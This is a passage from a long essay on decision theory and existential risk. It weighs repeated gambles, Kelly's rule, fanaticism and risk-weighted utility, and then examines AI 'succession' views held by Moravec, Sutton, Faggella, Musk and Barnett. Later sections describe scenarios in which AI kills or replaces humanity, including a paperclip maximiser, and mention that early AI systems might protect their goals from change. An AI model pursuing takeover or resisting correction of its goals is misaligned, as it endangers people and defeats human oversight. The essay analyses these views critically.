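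Thorstad also criticised Aschenbrenner's earlier model for treating consumption rather than technology as the source of danger. In the 2024 version, technology raises the danger directly, which seems to answer that complaint. The model still assumes that people can always make themselves safer by holding consumption steady and spending all further gains on protection. Thorstad's other complaint, that societies may not spend the money well, still applies.

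His argument can matter even to people who aren't fully persuaded by it, and so can the optimistic view. Suppose Ruth gives only a 1% chance to a future in which the danger passes quickly and humanity lasts a billion years. Humanity's expected future, by her estimate, is then about 10 million years long, and reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth about 100,000 years. People who dislike letting an unlikely but enormous future decide everything will find this unconvincing, but they should find the figure of ten trillion lives lost per second of delay equally unconvincing.

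### A safer future or a better one

Bostrom's advice to minimise existential risk also treats every surviving future as about equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) rejects this with an example in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. The world's governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government, but it would be authoritarian and hard to change, and would make the future 5% worse at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, the governments should accept the risk, because the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 if they do and 95 if they form the world government.

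An action can affect both the chance of survival and how much survival is worth. The world government adds 1 through the first effect and subtracts 5 through the second. Minimising existential risk is good advice only if the second effect is always small. It would be small if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. Bostrom has suggested that this may be roughly true, since many fairly good civilizations might gradually reach the best course.

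*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this is implausible. If one immortal dictator ruled the world, the future would depend on what the dictator happened to want, and someone who learned what was good might still not care about it. A better defence is that value may have an upper limit. A future in which a hundred billion people live free and wonderfully happy lives sounds close to the best possible, and few people would accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a small chance of something better. If value does have a limit, most decent futures would be about equally good.

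A practical objection is that most improvements don't last. In his work on long-term trajectories, Ord finds that making every later moment 1% better is worth as much as a 1% relative increase in the chance of survival. But if people would have made the same improvement a century later anyway, making it now is only an advance, and advances are worth comparatively little, whereas extinction is permanent.

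Some decisions about AI might be nearly as hard to undo. Whoever controls the first very powerful systems could permanently settle who holds power, what legal rights digital minds have, or who owns the resources of other planets. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying some of these decisions, for instance through international agreements that limit the computing power used for AI. A ten-year delay would shorten a billion-year future by one part in 100 million, so even a very small chance of a better decision would justify it. The same reasoning could favour going faster if the people likely to decide later would decide worse.

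### Protective technologies first

Technologies can advance at different speeds, so the choice isn't only between speeding them all up and slowing them all down. For example, people could develop vaccines and ways to detect new diseases before they learn to design viruses. Ord calls this differential progress, and Buterin's d/acc is one version of it.

Leigh applies the idea to biology. In his account, the danger depends on two stocks, dangerous capability and defensive capacity, and risk rises when the first grows faster than the second. Governments can slow the growth of dangerous capability by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and they can build defensive capacity through wastewater monitoring, stockpiles and vaccine platforms that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new disease. These measures don't require anyone to decide whether progress in general is too fast.

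*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes economic models in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology. In one, by Jones, growth is not harmful, but it draws on the same inventors as safety. Differential progress then means giving up whatever those inventors would otherwise have made.

Gan's model shows how this might work at an AI company. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. Suppose that at full speed the company would use half its computing power to develop stronger models. If it first spends a year on safety research alone, it can then follow the same development path a year late with an eighth of its computing power, and use the rest to continue the safety research.

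In Gan's scenario, catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed. A plan of this kind lowers that to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to keep the monthly risk below a set limit. Customers would get nothing for the first two years and would lose 13% of the value of five years' services. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If such research achieves little, the plan fails. But at Bostrom's rate of exchange, a billionth of the reduction in risk Gan describes would justify a year's delay, so someone who counts future generations would not need much confidence in the numbers.

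It is hard to know which technologies protect people. A better model of how viruses work helps people design both vaccines and viruses. Thorstad gives the example of a system for deflecting asteroids, which could also be used to push one towards the Earth. Large asteroids hit the Earth so rarely that the system might add more danger than it removes, and Ord has opposed developing it for this reason.

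If advancing everything together would be bad and advancing the protective part would be good, then advancing only the rest must be worse than advancing everything. People who love progress may not welcome this consequence of differential progress. Ord suspects that the rest could include much of science, technology and economic growth, and that the part worth advancing might be moral and institutional progress. Ruth could accept this without much regret. Oscar would have to accept a delay in the kind of progress he cares about most while the other kinds catch up, but if he wants discovery to go on for a million years, he has as much reason to wait as she does.

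## Betting civilization again and again

A society that survives one gamble for the sake of progress will probably face another. A risk that looks acceptable once is almost certain to destroy a society that keeps taking it, so it matters whether the society's rule for accepting risks ever requires it to stop.

Dourado raised the problem in the 2019 Cato Unbound symposium on Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments*. He imagined an action with an even chance of immediately tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilization. Expected wealth would rise by 50%, but he thought Cowen would refuse. Yet Cowen could not refuse every gamble that might end badly, because growth would then be nearly impossible. Dourado suggested two ways to be partly cautious. Society could reject any gamble that might annihilate civilization and maximise expected value in everything else. Or it could build some caution into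 its measure of wealth, though someone would have to decide how much.

He also asked whether it matters how common civilizations are. If the universe is full of them, losing ours might be a smaller loss to the whole, so he wondered whether the discovery of 'Oumuamua, an interstellar object that might be artificial, should make Cowen slightly bolder. (It would be little comfort to anyone on Earth.)

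In Cato Unbound's *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility*, Cowen rejects maximising "the expected value of civilization" and puts special weight on the harm of extinction. He "would say don't do it" to a double-or-nothing bet on the galaxy at odds of 51 to 49, but he doesn't give the odds at which he would accept. He admits that his book has no solution for cases where growth and safety conflict, though he thinks better institutions usually help with both.

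### Two Earths or none

In January 2022 Cowen put nearly the same bet to Sam Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism. He agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the greatest total happiness. He felt strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging gambles by expected value alone.

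Cowen offered Bankman-Fried a bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried first wanted to know that the two Earths would not interact, because otherwise people might have settled the second one anyway. On that condition, he agreed to the bet. Cowen asked whether playing again and again wouldn't lead to nonexistence, and Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

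If two Earths are worth 2, one is worth 1 and none is worth 0, the break-even risk is 50%, so a 49% risk is barely acceptable. At that risk, each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02.

| Rounds | Earths if every round succeeds | Chance that anything survives | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.2 |

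After ten rounds, the expected number of Earths is 22% higher than at the start, but the chance that any are left is only about 1 in 840. Every further round raises the expected number again, so there is no best point to stop, and someone who keeps playing to maximize it is certain to lose everything eventually.

Risk neutrality leads to this result only if the second Earth is worth as much as the first. On the person-affecting view it is worth nothing, since its inhabitants would exist only because of the bet. Oscar should also be unimpressed if he values people finding things out for the first time, because people on a second Earth would mostly rediscover what people on the first already knew. The bet appeals to people who, like Bankman-Fried, think value rises in proportion to the number of good lives. He told Cowen that research into longer lives didn't much interest him, because creating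 new people costs less.

He later received a 25-year prison sentence for defrauding FTX's customers (Confino, 2024, *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*). His crime makes the interview uncomfortable to read, but it doesn't show that he got the arithmetic wrong.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet at even money. Noise on the line makes some of the results wrong. If each result is right with probability q and he stakes everything each time, his expected wealth after N bets is (2q)ᴺ times his starting wealth. No other strategy has a higher expected value. With q = 0.51, the odds and payoffs are the same as in the game with the Earths. Kelly remarked that the high expected value would be "little comfort" to the gambler, who would probably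 be broke.

Suppose he stakes only a fraction f of his wealth each time. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run he wins a share q of his bets, so his growth rate per bet approaches

G = q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, which is 2% here. The next table gives his wealth after 1,000 bets as a multiple of what he started with. A typical gambler wins 510 of those bets.

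| Stake each time | Expected wealth | Typical wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 400 million | 0 |

In the lower rows, a few enormous winners raise the expected wealth, while most gamblers lose nearly everything. Staking everything gives the greatest expected wealth, but staking 2% gives the fastest long-run growth. Hilda, the minister who values growth for itself, would have to decide whether by growth she means greater expected wealth or faster long-run growth.

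Kelly pointed out that his rule applies only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings and choose how much to bet. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings. Many ordinary risks are somewhat like that, since a failed factory costs its owners a limited amount and the rest of the economy carries on. With a technology that might kill everyone, the only possible bets are everything and nothing, and under Kelly's rule the right bet is nothing.

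### What Samuelson thought was wrong with the rule

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, the economist Paul Samuelson (2011) accepted that someone who follows Kelly's rule is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long enough run, but denied that everyone should therefore follow it. Although another strategy will usually do worse, the rare cases in which it does better may matter enough to make up for this, as they do for a risk-neutral person.

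Kelly's stake is right for any fixed number of bets only if the gambler has log utility (γ = 1). At γ = 2, the best stake at these odds is about 1%. Kelly himself wrote that if the game stops after N bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends Kelly's rule for investors but agrees that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation in which gamblers start with 1,000 and make 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage. Of 1,000 gamblers who followed the rule, 166 finished with more than 100,000, but the unluckiest finished with 18. When they halved their stakes, the worst result was 145, and only one passed 100,000.

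Some people think this debate gives too much weight to utility. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* instead evaluates gambles by growth over time, and argues that people can justify reckless behaviour by choosing a convenient utility function. Civilization has only one history, so an average over imaginary histories may seem irrelevant. But maximising the growth rate is mathematically the same as maximising log utility, and Bankman-Fried could still ask why he should value Earths logarithmically.

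Applying Kelly's rule to extinction has another problem. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so ruin counts as infinitely bad, and the rule would forbid even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction for any prize. But the careful path always carries some risk too, so every option would count as infinitely bad and the rule could not rank them.

Economists' models of AI risk avoid this by treating extinction as a finite loss. In Jones's model with log utility, doubling everyone's income raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to about 6.7. That justifies a risk of up to about 10%, so his planner would refuse Cowen's bet. But the planner would accept a 49% risk if incomes rose about 320-fold, and a second 49% risk if they then rose another 81,000-fold. Treating extinction as a finite loss makes it possible to compare options, but it also means the planner can keep accepting high risks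 if the gains are large enough.

### The devil's tickets

Refusing to play at 51 to 49 is easy, but it is harder when the odds are much better. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years at 99.9% of that probability. Each further swap also multiplies the years by ten and barely lowers the odds. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

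Beckstead and Thomas show that every way of valuing such gambles has an unattractive feature. On a "reckless" theory, however good a sure thing is, some tiny chance of an enormous prize is better. On a "timid" theory, a tiny extra risk is sometimes not worth taking, however much it would increase the prize. The only alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that one gamble could beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if value has an upper limit and reckless if it doesn't.

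Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for recklessness, which he calls Fanaticism. In his main example, $2,000 could either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research on running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter, with a minuscule chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He admits that he finds choosing the research counterintuitive, but he thinks people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. This is a reason to distrust the intuition against long shots, but not to think the opposite view is right.

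His stronger argument is that the alternatives are worse. If the total value of the world has an upper limit, how much good we can do depends on how close the world already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough wonderful things had happened in remote galaxies long ago, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people might be worth almost nothing. Wilkinson makes the same kind of objection using events in ancient Egypt, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* he defends it against later critics.

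A limit on value can also make people absurdly cautious. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is close to the limit, and you would get those years if a fair coin lands heads. You could instead choose a gamble that gives you 10⁸⁰ years on heads but adds one second of misery on tails. Beckstead and Thomas note that the timid choice may be to turn this down to avoid the extra second of misery.

Recklessness also has strange results in the St Petersburg game, where a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, so a reckless person would give back whatever they won to play again, even though every possible prize is finite. Recklessness also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. Someone who would give up a sure good for a tiny chance of a huge finite prize should be at least as keen on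 the same chance of an infinite one. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he found infinities really hard to think about, but his view of finite bets leads almost directly to them.

The popular solution of ignoring very small probabilities works badly for repeated bets. If Bankman-Fried ignored anything less likely than one in a million, he would reject a plan to play 21 rounds, since the chance of surviving all of them is lower than that. But if he considered the rounds one at a time, he would never stop, since each has a 51% chance of success.

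It is hard to say which drawbacks are worth accepting in a theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities. But nobody needs to settle that question to judge a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone, because neither 10% nor the remaining 90% is tiny. The question matters more when people cite astronomical numbers of future lives to argue for speed or for safety.

### Caution beyond expected value

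Someone might agree that a second Earth would be as good as the first and still think a 49% chance of losing everything is too high. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory, risk-weighted expected utility, on which this is rational. Ordinary expected value starts with a gamble's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak's theory lets a cautious person multiply by a smaller number instead. *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (Buchak 2023) gives an example in which that number is the square of the probability, so 0.8 becomes 0.64 and 0.4 becomes 0.16.

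In the opening example, a working technology is worth 125 and leaving it off is worth 100. With these weights, Ruth should switch it on only if

(1 − p)² × 125 ≥ 100

so her break-even risk falls from 20% to about 10.6%. For Cowen's bet it falls from 50% to 29%. When the risks are small, squaring roughly halves the break-even risk, so an Oscar who could accept 0.09% could now accept about 0.045%. This much caution therefore changes the answer far less than the choice of what to value, which moved Oscar's break-even risk between 0 and 90%.

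This kind of caution doesn't protect anyone against bets with larger prizes either. A 51% chance of success gets a weight of about 0.26, so a cautious player would refuse to risk one Earth to win two or three, but would risk it to win five. If each new bet offered five times what they then had, they would keep playing until they lost.

Buchak also compares three kinds of charity with the same expected utility. The first provides a small, certain benefit, the second makes a disaster such as nuclear war less likely, and the third makes something wonderful, such as settling space, more likely. People who are cautious in her sense prefer preventing the disaster to the certain benefit, and the certain benefit to the chance of something wonderful. But people who dislike *unknown* probabilities prefer the certain benefit to both others. Their attitude matters for AI because nobody knows p. If Ruth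 knows only that p lies between 5% and 25%, and she is as averse to this uncertainty as possible, she will act as if p were 25% and leave the technology off.

A cautious person won't always favour survival. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) notes that extinction may not be the worst outcome, because humanity could instead have a billion years of misery. In his example, a billion very happy years have a probability of one in 100,000, and a billion miserable ones have a probability of one in ten million. The miserable future is as bad as the happy one is good. Expected value strongly favours preventing extinction, since the happy future is 100 times as likely.

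Pettigrew then raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is milder than squaring them. The happy future's weight falls to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's rises to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, and under the theory it is best to give money to a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity. Pettigrew does not endorse this conclusion. He says many people will treat it as a refutation of the values he started from, but he stays neutral. The reply *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* argues that even a very cautious person need not hasten extinction, because people could reduce the future risks directly. That seems right where such reductions are possible, since someone who fears a worldwide tyranny can work against it.

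People also differ in how cautious they are, so a decision for everyone has to combine their attitudes somehow. Pettigrew imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. They want the summit equally and fear injury equally, but five would take the risk and three would not. The leader has to choose without asking them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. Buchak holds that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Pettigrew finds this too strong, because a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are too cautious to want them. He would give cautious people extra weight without letting them veto the decision.

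### When progress has a limit

A ceiling on progress limits how long Oscar would keep betting. Suppose he cares about how far progress gets, and humanity is at 0.1 on a scale where the ceiling is 1. Each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the current level and a 49% chance of ending civilization. He would bet up to three times, reaching 0.8 if he won them all, but civilization would have only a 13% chance of surviving that long. He would refuse a fourth bet because it could only raise the level from 0.8 to 1.

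A higher ceiling makes this worse. If progress could still multiply what we have by 10³⁰, he would play 99 rounds, with about one chance in 10²⁹ of surviving them all. Sandberg and Manheim give good reasons to think that value is finite, but a finite limit offers little protection if it is extremely high.

More importantly, anyone who refuses Cowen's game has one Earth forever, while people who refuse a dangerous technology may still make the same discoveries later. Winning the bet on the technology may therefore only bring those discoveries sooner.

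As before, the value of saving time depends on whether growth ever ends. If know-how grows 2% a year forever, saving 35 years would double it at every later date. An Oscar who cared about the level of know-how would accept a 49% risk of extinction for that, and would accept the same risk again to save another 35 years. If growth stops at a ceiling and he counts the years spent there, as in the million-year example, saving 35 years justifies a risk of only about 0.0035%.

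## If machines carried progress on without people

An asteroid that killed everyone would also end discovery, because it would leave no researchers or laboratories. Most of Oscar's break-even risks rest on the assumption that a failed technology would do the same. But an advanced AI that killed everyone would still have its computers and power stations, and it might go on to make every discovery that people would have made. If Oscar values only progress, human extinction could then be no loss by his standards.

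In AI succession, AI systems replace humans and carry on civilization. Some people would welcome this, including a few who build AI. Others think it would be a disaster, but a smaller one than an asteroid impact.

### How sure Oscar would have to be

Suppose that if the technology kills everyone, there is a probability c that the machines carry progress on as well as people would have on the fast path. Otherwise progress ends. In the earlier million-year example, a failure that was worth 0 to Oscar is now worth c times as much as a success, and his break-even risk becomes:

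| Chance that the machines carry on (c) | If he counts years at the ceiling | If he counts the next century's advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.10% | any risk |
| 50% | 0.18% | any risk |
| 90% | 0.9% | any risk |
| 99% | 9% | any risk |
| 99.9% | 90% | any risk |

If Oscar counts years at the ceiling, a 50% chance that the machines carry on only doubles the risk he can accept, because the careful path already gives him nearly everything he wants. He would have to be about 99.91% sure that the machines would carry on before he could accept certain extinction. If he counts only the next century's advance, a 10% chance is enough for him to accept it.

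The table also works if Oscar is certain the machines will carry on but values their discoveries at only a fraction c of human ones. If he values people finding things out for the first time, and only human beings count as people, c is 0, and for him an AI that kills everyone is as bad as an asteroid that does. If he values discovery by any mind that understands what it finds, c could be close to 1. He didn't have to choose between these two views while only humans made discoveries.

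Machines might even do better than people. If they would keep making discoveries for ten million years, while a human civilization would last only one million, Oscar should hope that the technology fails.

### Who would welcome a successor

The roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as humanity's offspring in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). He advised people to give them every advantage and to "bow out when we can no longer contribute", though he expected the machines to provide us with a comfortable retirement first. Moravec seems to care most about intelligence. He saw the machines as ourselves in a more powerful form, so he thought what mattered about us would survive.

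Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on artificial brains, expected a much worse transition. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people. Cosmists would want to build them, and Terrans would want to stop them from doing so because the machines might exterminate us. He thought the resulting war could kill billions. De Garis was torn but leaned towards the Cosmists. They value godlike intelligence for its own sake, almost as a religion, and their argument depends little on whether the artilects would enjoy their lives.

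Google co-founder Larry Page argued about this subject with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in 2015. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, described the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, repeats Tegmark's account that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. According to Tegmark, Page also thought things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page seems to want new kinds of minds to exist and flourish, but Tegmark's memory of a party conversation is weak evidence of what Page thinks.

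Richard Sutton has explained himself at more length. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which machines learn by trial and error, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons why succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable:

1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can decide how the world should be run.
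2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The last step is doubtful within a single species, since most countries are not run by their cleverest people. It seems more plausible between species, because humans decide what happens to chimpanzees. But even if all four steps are right, inevitability is no reason to approve of the outcome. People try to avoid dying early even though everyone's death is inevitable.

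Sutton has a separate reason to approve. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed things. People already create new intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. Designed minds would understand it and could improve it, and he thinks we should be proud to have started the transition to designed things. Landymore quotes him calling humans "the most interesting part of the universe right now", and reports that he would accept our disappearance if we were really holding the universe back. Of all these people, Sutton sounds the most like Oscar, because he values intelligence largely for what it can go on to understand and build.

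According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is the most active campaigner. He wants people to build a "worthy successor", which he defines as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, "determine the future path of life itself" (from a 2025 WIRED article, in a passage reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society). According to WIRED, he requires it to be conscious and to keep generating new kinds of experience. He compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asks why we should insist on this torch if another could carry the flame much further. His ultimate goal is partly the welfare of the new minds, which he thinks could feel bliss beyond anything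 we can imagine, and partly the endless growth of what minds can do.

Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, 2026) presents being succeeded by machines as humanity's calling. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes its claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon". The essay takes up Musk's comparison of humanity to a bootloader, a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In 2014 Musk hoped that humans were not just a bootloader, but in October 2026 he called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the full post and the reaction of the AI critic Gary Marcus, who concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post doesn't say that people should die out, and *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving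 as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that he still worries about AI safety. If Musk values anything here as an end in itself, it is the spread of intelligence.

### How common the view is

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium on worthy successors that Faggella organized at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help to shape American AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AI systems learn from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. (A library is full of human writing too, but few people would think that saving the library made up for killing all its readers.)

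Vox concludes that this view is not fringe and is becoming highly influential. But an invitation-only meeting on the subject is poor evidence of how many people hold the view, and some of the guests disagreed with it. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the room he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was "probably the only room in the country" where most people would disagree with Carson.

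Other observers think successionists are few. Landymore quotes Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, who says that few people hold the belief but that they are in positions of great influence. Shapiro (2026), who once held it, calls its supporters a "growing, but still small" group in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. Teslo, who had just moved to San Francisco, found the belief uncommon there too, though she overheard people say they could accept all humans disappearing if something better took our place. These are personal impressions, not survey results, but the view is probably rare even among people who work on AI, and very rare among everyone else.

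Higher figures usually refer to support for something other than human extinction. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026), for example, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports "handover", in which people would let a trustworthy AI direct the future. Humans would survive a handover, perhaps very comfortably, so someone can support it and still think extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

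Other people want humans to become something else. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes building machines that replace us from changing ourselves, for example by copying human minds onto computers. Torres thinks the second would also end our species, because the new beings would find ordinary humans useless and in the way. That may happen, but it isn't inevitable. People have wiped out many animals that were in their way, yet they also spend a lot of money conserving others, such as pandas.

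### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, wants to speed AI up but doesn't want it to replace people. He agrees that replacement would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people now alive. But he claims it would not be the loss described in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", where extinction mattered so much because it wiped out a vast future.

Barnett reads Bostrom's argument as being about events that would end all intelligent life from Earth, such as the impact of a huge asteroid. AI systems that destroyed humanity, however, would presumably still be running, and could build their own civilization and settle the galaxy. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement, because the astronomical future would still happen with different inhabitants. The loss would be the eight billion people alive now. He therefore thinks we should weigh the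 risk to them against what AI could do for them, such as curing diseases and making them much richer.

Barnett adds that the danger and the benefit of AI both come from its capability. Nearly every story about AI killing everyone assumes that it is extraordinarily capable. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, imagines an AI that quickly develops molecular machines as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett points out that such machines could also cure ageing.

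He would, for example, accept a one-year delay to AI if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay if it cut the probability by only one point, because he thinks nearly a billion people who might have been saved would die of disease and old age in the meantime.

We can check both examples by counting deaths. About 62 million people die each year, and one percentage point of extinction risk equals 80 million expected deaths among people now alive.

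| | Deaths during the delay | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| One year, ten points | 62 million | 800 million |
| Ten years, one point | 620 million | 80 million |

Barnett's figure of nearly a billion looks too high, but under these assumptions his answers are right. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 15 months, compared with more than 10 million years in "Astronomical Waste".

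The second answer is less secure than the first because it assumes that AI would start preventing nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived. Barnett himself stresses that medical progress needs factories, supply chains and supporting industries, and that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners. If AI prevented only a tenth of the deaths in its first ten years, the delay would lose 62 million lives and save 80 million, so he should accept it.

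The comparison with Bostrom depends on how good the machines' civilization would be. Suppose Ruth counts future lives and thinks theirs would be worth, on average, 90% as much as ours. Replacement then destroys a tenth of the future's value instead of all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, avoiding one percentage point of risk is still worth a delay of about a million years. For the acceptable delay to fall to 15 months, she would have to think that the two civilizations were almost exactly equal in value, or that the machines' was better.

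Barnett's second argument avoids this problem. He doubts that anyone can predict the far future well enough to act on it. Researchers have plenty of data on housing policy and still disagree about its effects over 20 or 30 years. Nobody would support a devastating war because someone calculated that it would bring huge benefits over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should likewise depend on the effects we can foresee with some confidence, which are mostly effects on people now alive.

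He is right that most long-range forecasts are worthless, but we can very safely predict that if humans die out, there will still be no humans in a billion years. It is harder to predict whether what replaces us will be better or worse. Barnett challenges people who want delay to show that it would put the future on a permanently better course, rather than merely postpone a transition to machine control that is coming anyway. They could answer that the first powerful AI systems might protect their goals from change, so extra time spent getting those goals right could matter for as long as the systems lasted. Nobody knows how likely that is.

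Barnett also thinks that AI is very unlikely to kill everyone and that a pause would hardly reduce the risk. In his view, aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is a good reason to expect steady improvement in systems that fail in small ways. But people can fix what went wrong only if they survive it, so this process could not correct an AI failure that killed everyone.

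### Whether anyone would be there

If the new machines experience nothing, a galaxy full of them might be worth no more than the economy of unconscious machines that doubled every year. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raises this worry in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). If we are lucky, he writes, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. If we are unlucky, only a few kinds of information processing produce consciousness, and the machines that outcompete us might not use them. He writes that losing consciousness forever would be a loss, "maybe a total loss".

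Barnett replies that this worry rests on confusion, because it assumes without justification that living tissue has some special power to produce moral value that a sophisticated machine would lack.

Alexander's worry that unconscious machines could carry progress on doesn't depend on assuming that machines can't be conscious, though some people do assume this. It requires only that some intelligent systems be conscious and others not, whatever they are made of. The human brain suggests that this is possible, since much of what it does, such as keeping us upright on a moving bus, is skilful but unconscious. One silicon mind could be conscious while another, equally good at physics, was not. Commercial and military competition rewards what machines can do, whether or not they feel anything, so the worry would remain even if we were sure that machines *can* be conscious.

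Faggella instead replies that he agrees an unconscious machine would be unworthy, and that this is why he made consciousness a condition. But there is no agreed test for consciousness. A system that has learned from billions of human sentences can describe a sunset movingly whether or not it has ever enjoyed anything. Nobody would be left to notice the mistake if we handed the world to a successor that only seemed conscious.

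Consciousness matters to Oscar too. The theory in the sealed vault was worth little until a physicist understood it, and understanding, as people usually mean it, involves being aware of something. If Oscar thinks there is only an even chance that the machines would understand their discoveries in this way, then c is at most 50%. Someone who thinks problem-solving alone is enough can set c higher, but would also have to accept that there was something good about the theory in the vault before anyone understood it.

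### Paperclips

A conscious machine might still want something worthless. The standard example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In Alexander's pessimistic story, this AI kills all humans, turns the galaxy into paperclips, and destroys all records of human history because they contain useful atoms. It has no art or philosophy, and it does science only to make better paperclip machinery.

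Such an AI would make a lot of progress for a while, since mining asteroids and building starships require excellent physics. But it wants science for the same sort of reason as Ruth does. If someone offered it a warehouse containing all the paperclips it could ever make, it would take the warehouse and cancel the research. Even without that offer, it would eventually stop. A laboratory contains metal, and once further research would yield fewer extra paperclips than that metal would, the AI should melt the laboratory down.

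How much Oscar loses depends again on what he values. If he cares about the final level of useful know-how, the AI might get close to the ceiling before it stopped doing research. If he values years of discovery, most of them would never happen. Some subjects might never begin. Alexander suspects that music is a by-product of how human brains happen to work, and that art may come partly from a wish to show off. Machines with other drives might have neither. Discovery could also end if the AI had a pleasant goal. An AI that wanted only to feel blissful could reach the most blissful state possible and see no reason to find out anything more.

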